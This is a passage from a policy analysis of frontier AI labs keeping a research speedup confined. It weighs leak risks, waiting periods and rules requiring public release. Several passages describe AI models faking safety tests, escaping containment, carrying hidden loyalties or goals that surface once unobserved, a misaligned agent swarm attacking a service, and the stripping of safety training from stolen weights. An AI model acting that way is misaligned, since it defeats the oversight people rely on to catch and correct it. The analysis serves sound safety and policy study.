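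- Its closest rivals are one to three months behind and have similar compute.
- Its security is no better than the labs' security in 2026.
- No government takes over the project or stops it.

| What stays inside | Likely duration | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Any rumour of a surge | 1–3 months | Gossip or an accident |
| Convincing evidence of a surge | 3–6 months | A periodic report, an evaluator or several staff speaking at once |
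| The best model, as a product | 4–24 months | A rival's product, or the need for money |
| The weights, against a determined state | 3 months to the whole surge | Spies who already had access |
| Abilities like those the leader had at the start, against its closest rivals | 1–4 months | The rivals' own research |
| The same abilities, against developers with much less compute | 6–20 months | Their own research and the spread of methods |

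Rumours would probably come out about as fast as news of Mythos Preview did. Convincing evidence would take longer. METR needed 11 weeks even with Anthropic's help, and a company that wanted silence would offer none. A few trusted people working with AI staff might hide a surge for more than six months. The chance that outsiders would still lack good evidence after a year is perhaps only one in ten, because suppliers, spies, former staff and investors would all be looking.

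The range for the best model is wide because the length of confinement depends on competition. A company whose rivals were close behind would probably release something comparable after a few months, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that was clearly ahead could sell an older model until its money ran low, which is the basis for the two-year figure.

The cases give hardly any guidance on how long the weights would stay confined. A thief with access could copy them in about a month, so confinement could end within three months. But a surge that lasted less than a year could well finish before an unprepared agency gained access.

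The estimate for the closest rivals is the time they would need to reach the leader's starting point. It is close to the gaps among American labs in 2026, plus a little for what the leader has in house. Once they reached that point, the rivals could begin surges of their own and hold the gap steady, but they would not catch up with the leader's newest model until the leader slowed down. The range for developers with less compute starts from the four to nine months by which open-weight and Chinese models trailed in 2026, and adds up to a year for the loss of distillation.

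A different pace of AI progress would change these durations less than it would change their importance, because most of the forces move at human speed. If outsiders needed three to six months to get convincing evidence, the leader would by then have made 6 to 12 months of normal progress at twice the normal pace, 12 to 24 months at four times, and 30 to 60 months at ten times.

The most important assumption is that rivals can start the same surge soon after the leader. If the leader's speedup depended on an insight nobody else found, or on far more compute than its rivals had, rivals would stay at the normal pace, and the gap after six months would be 21 months of normal progress instead of 12. If a rival was only one month behind and followed the same path, the gap would settle at 4 months.

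## Would a leak make the outcome safer or more dangerous?

News of a surge would probably get out within months, and sometimes a model or a method would too. Whether a leak would make the outcome safer depends on what gets out and who receives it. A press report that one company's research has sped up gives voters and officials a chance to respond, whereas a criminal gang copying the company's weights gives them another emergency to deal with.

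People also disagree because they fear different disasters. Those who worry most that the leading company's AI will escape human control want outsiders to examine it. Those who worry that a few executives could use it to take power want other groups to have equally strong systems. Those who worry about engineered pandemics or a reckless race want very few groups to have such systems.

| Who receives it | News of a surge | Insights | Weights |
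|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safer: people can press the company and the government to act | More dangerous: anyone with enough chips speeds up | More dangerous: nobody can recall the copies |
| The home government | Safer, if more than one branch hears it | Little change | Uncertain: better security, but perhaps a new monopoly |
| A rival lab | Uncertain: it may race harder or agree to slow down | More dangerous, unless they are safety methods | More dangerous: the leader loses its room to slow down |
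| A hostile state | Uncertain: it may negotiate, steal or attack | More dangerous | Most dangerous, if it has the chips |
| Criminals | Little change | Little change: they can't afford to train a frontier model | More dangerous: they can misuse it without supervision |

These judgements are rough, and people dispute several of them.

### Why confinement could be dangerous

Companies usually run their main safety tests between building a model and releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that this is too late to prevent the worst outcome. Suppose a company lets a model do AI research on its own, and that model builds a stronger one that could overpower humanity. The stronger model's goals depend on its builder's goals. If the builder had bad goals, or served only a few people, keeping the stronger model from the public would fix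 neither problem. The stronger model might also fake its way through the safety tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, or escape.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-4 takes over all the research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. Nobody else acts in time because only the company and a few senior officials have seen the capability surge, while the public is using models that are months old.

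The post therefore advises against delaying a public release unless the company also slows its development and its own use of the model. When people can use models close to the frontier, they see how fast AI is moving, and outside safety researchers get stronger systems to study and work with. The author thinks sharing a model only with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of these benefits.

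Public access also spreads power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. People who plan a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI workers that obeyed one leader would not refuse, and a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that other people trusted. A group with sole access to a much stronger model could also plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop it. The danger from sole access grows with the model's lead over others, so a confined surge would make it worse.

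Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Neither step requires copying the weights. If an authoritarian government stole the weights, a second small group would have the capabilities too.

Some insiders have leaked secrets to stop one country from having a monopoly. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944 because he thought it dangerous for the United States alone to have the bomb. Half a century later he suggested that his spying might have helped prevent an atomic war, which nobody can test. Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb within a few more years anyway, so Hall's spying changed only when the American monopoly ended. An employee who leaked a model's weights during a surge could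 change more than the timing, because a copy might reach a group that would never have caught up by itself.

### Why spread could be dangerous

A company with a lead could use the extra time to make its AI safer. Amodei argued in September that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models, and that another year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If a rival gets the leader's methods, the leader loses that time because it can no longer pause without falling behind. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to countries in its essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

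Each additional company that joined a surge could also lose control of its own AI. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He noted that milder incidents had happened across the industry.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company running a surge has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If three companies run surges independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 14%. Outside scrutiny might cut each company's risk to 3%, but the combined risk from three companies would still be 9%, more than the 5% for one company without scrutiny. A single company under outside scrutiny would be safest, at 3%.

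This calculation probably overstates the danger of spread. If every lab would make the same mistake, three labs are hardly more dangerous than one. The leader's closest rivals were only a month or two behind in 2026, so they would probably reach a surge without a leak. A leak adds the most risk when it reaches a group that couldn't have reached one on its own.

Stolen weights are the clearest case for secrecy because a thief gets them without most of the developer's safeguards. The classifiers that screen requests and the systems that watch for misuse run on the developer's servers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps little once someone else has the weights. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer also can't revoke a thief's access to the weights the way it can close a customer's account.

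The June post responds to the fear of misuse, but its argument applies only when the developer keeps the weights. Its author accepts that withholding a model that could help cause a catastrophe probably makes the next few weeks or months safer. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because gradual releases teach society what the models can do and give more defenders access to them. A long delay followed by a sudden release could leave everyone less prepared. The author thinks faster research at other companies is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models, but guesses that the benefits still outweigh it.

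### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

The argument for protecting a lead assumes that the leader would give up some of it. Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is the best available test. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to give itself time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved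 staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic therefore used some of its lead for safety work.

But Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which The Straits Times linked to competition and pressure from investors.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these steps would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

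| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

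The estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on the same model, so they don't confirm each other. The delays are short because research continues during a wait, using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Pushing back a training run slows progress even less, since the rest of the research carries on. Lifland thinks the shared model understates that delay a little. Amodei's six-week delay may well have hurt Anthropic's business a good deal while barely slowing its progress.

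If these estimates scale linearly, a company would have to delay using each new model by about six months to gain one of Amodei's extra years, and by about a year to gain two.

American companies' lead over China limits how long they could wait alone. A 60-day wait that bound only American companies would use up about four months of a lead that has averaged seven months. A surge would widen the lead, so they may be able to wait longer than this suggests. But a thief with the weights and enough chips could leave them almost no time to wait.

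Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This fallback depends on having a lead, so even people who think the lead is too short have reason to protect it.

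Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules most advocates ask for would affect the race by only 1–2%, starting from a tenfold American advantage in compute. That may be right for testing and reporting, which take few resources, but a waiting period is a much bigger request.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) made generous assumptions about the 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude led to superintelligence and all progress stopped during each wait, people would gain 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, but he still considered it hopelessly inadequate. He also objected to Amodei's reasoning about the race, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals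 do.

Amodei had already answered this kind of argument. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company's safety practices spread because they help it recruit. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost everyone would welcome this kind of spread, since a rival that copies a better safety method becomes less dangerous.

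Amodei admits that leading the field makes this influence stronger but also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set a good example draws others into the race. He adds that Anthropic could set the example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent.

Anthropic's 14 days fit the claim that close rivals limit how much caution a leader will accept. They don't show that a leader far ahead would be more careful, because no company has yet been in that position. A wide lead would ease the pressure from rivals, but investors would still want results, and executives might decide that finishing first was the fastest way to be safe.

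### Making companies release a model before using it for research

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. In his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for research unless Fable was also on sale. Based on the date Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to release models sooner.

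Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build the next model. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

This argument is convincing for a model that misbehaves on its own, but less so for one that does whatever its user asks. An obedient model could be dangerous if released to the public but quite safe if only honest researchers use it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because hackers could have used it, so the restriction is weak evidence about whether the model would sabotage Anthropic's research.

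Ninety days without incident might also prove little. AdamYedidia came to support Patel's proposal but doubted this part of it. A model with hidden goals could behave well while the public was watching. And if public models refused to do advanced AI research, as Patel suggests they might, nobody outside the company would see the model do the work that worries people most.

Even so, the rule would stop a surge from advancing far beyond what the public could see. Brinton proposed a similar rule a week earlier, arguing that hidden models needlessly intensify the arms race. He expected that labs could keep their revenue and the United States could keep its lead. The June post from the AI Futures Project also favoured public release first, at least for models nearly able to automate AI research. Under all versions, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can still block or ban users.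 However, rivals would gain by distilling the model, and a company might rush its safeguards to start the clock. Someone would also have to check what the company was running internally.

### Would a rival stop or speed up?

A rival that learned of a surge would have a strong reason to hurry. If the leader is moving at four times the normal pace and the rival starts its own surge three months later, the rival ends up 12 months of normal progress behind. If the rival responds to the news by moving chips from customers to research and starts its surge a month sooner, the gap ends up at 9 months, and each further month saved cuts it by another three.

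Secrecy doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a rival that can't see the leader's work may assume the worst. That is why Patel expects his rule to calm the race.

The autumn of 2026 is a partial test of this question, because Amodei and METR both said publicly that AI was speeding up research. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills reports that Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The news made it easier for companies to discuss a joint slowdown, but it didn't make either leader stop alone.

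A race can start without news of a surge, but an agreement can't, because governments can't negotiate about a surge they haven't heard of. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies wrote an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China on AI incidents.

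A hostile state could also respond with theft or sabotage, and Beijing will learn of any surge that the American public is told about. The news is more likely to lead to talks if it comes with evidence that the leading company is slowing down. A company that announces only that it is pulling ahead gives other states a reason to act quickly.

### Sharing the news without the methods

METR's November assessment is the best evidence that a company can share news of its progress while keeping the details secret. Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, but Mowshowitz wrote that the assessment still led many people to expect faster progress, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts within five days.

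An incomplete account can still help a follower. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out important technical details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report to make clear what people could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Soviet engineers used it as a guide to the problems they had to solve. Spies supplied many of the missing details, including the design of the plutonium bomb.

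METR's published findings gave rivals much less than that, mainly confirmation that using AI for AI research was producing results. OpenAI probably already knew this from its own work. A developer further behind could learn more from the findings, especially if it also had a source inside Anthropic.

Secrecy also makes the evidence harder for outsiders to judge. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without giving it away, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement. A government might want more than METR's judgement before it imposed a costly slowdown. Evaluators could privately show the full evidence to cleared officials, which would reveal much less to rivals than publishing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that heads of state could also use AI to seize power, so it would be safer if legislators saw the evidence too.

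A company's own announcements are a weaker substitute. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that the danger of catastrophe from its July models was low. METR agreed, but its warning about the early-warning threshold was not public until November.

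A company moving at four times the normal pace would make about 15 months of ordinary progress during a 113-day delay. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would place evaluators inside every frontier company. An evaluator who was there all year could warn officials within days, as long as the company could not use its right to remove confidential material to block the warning.
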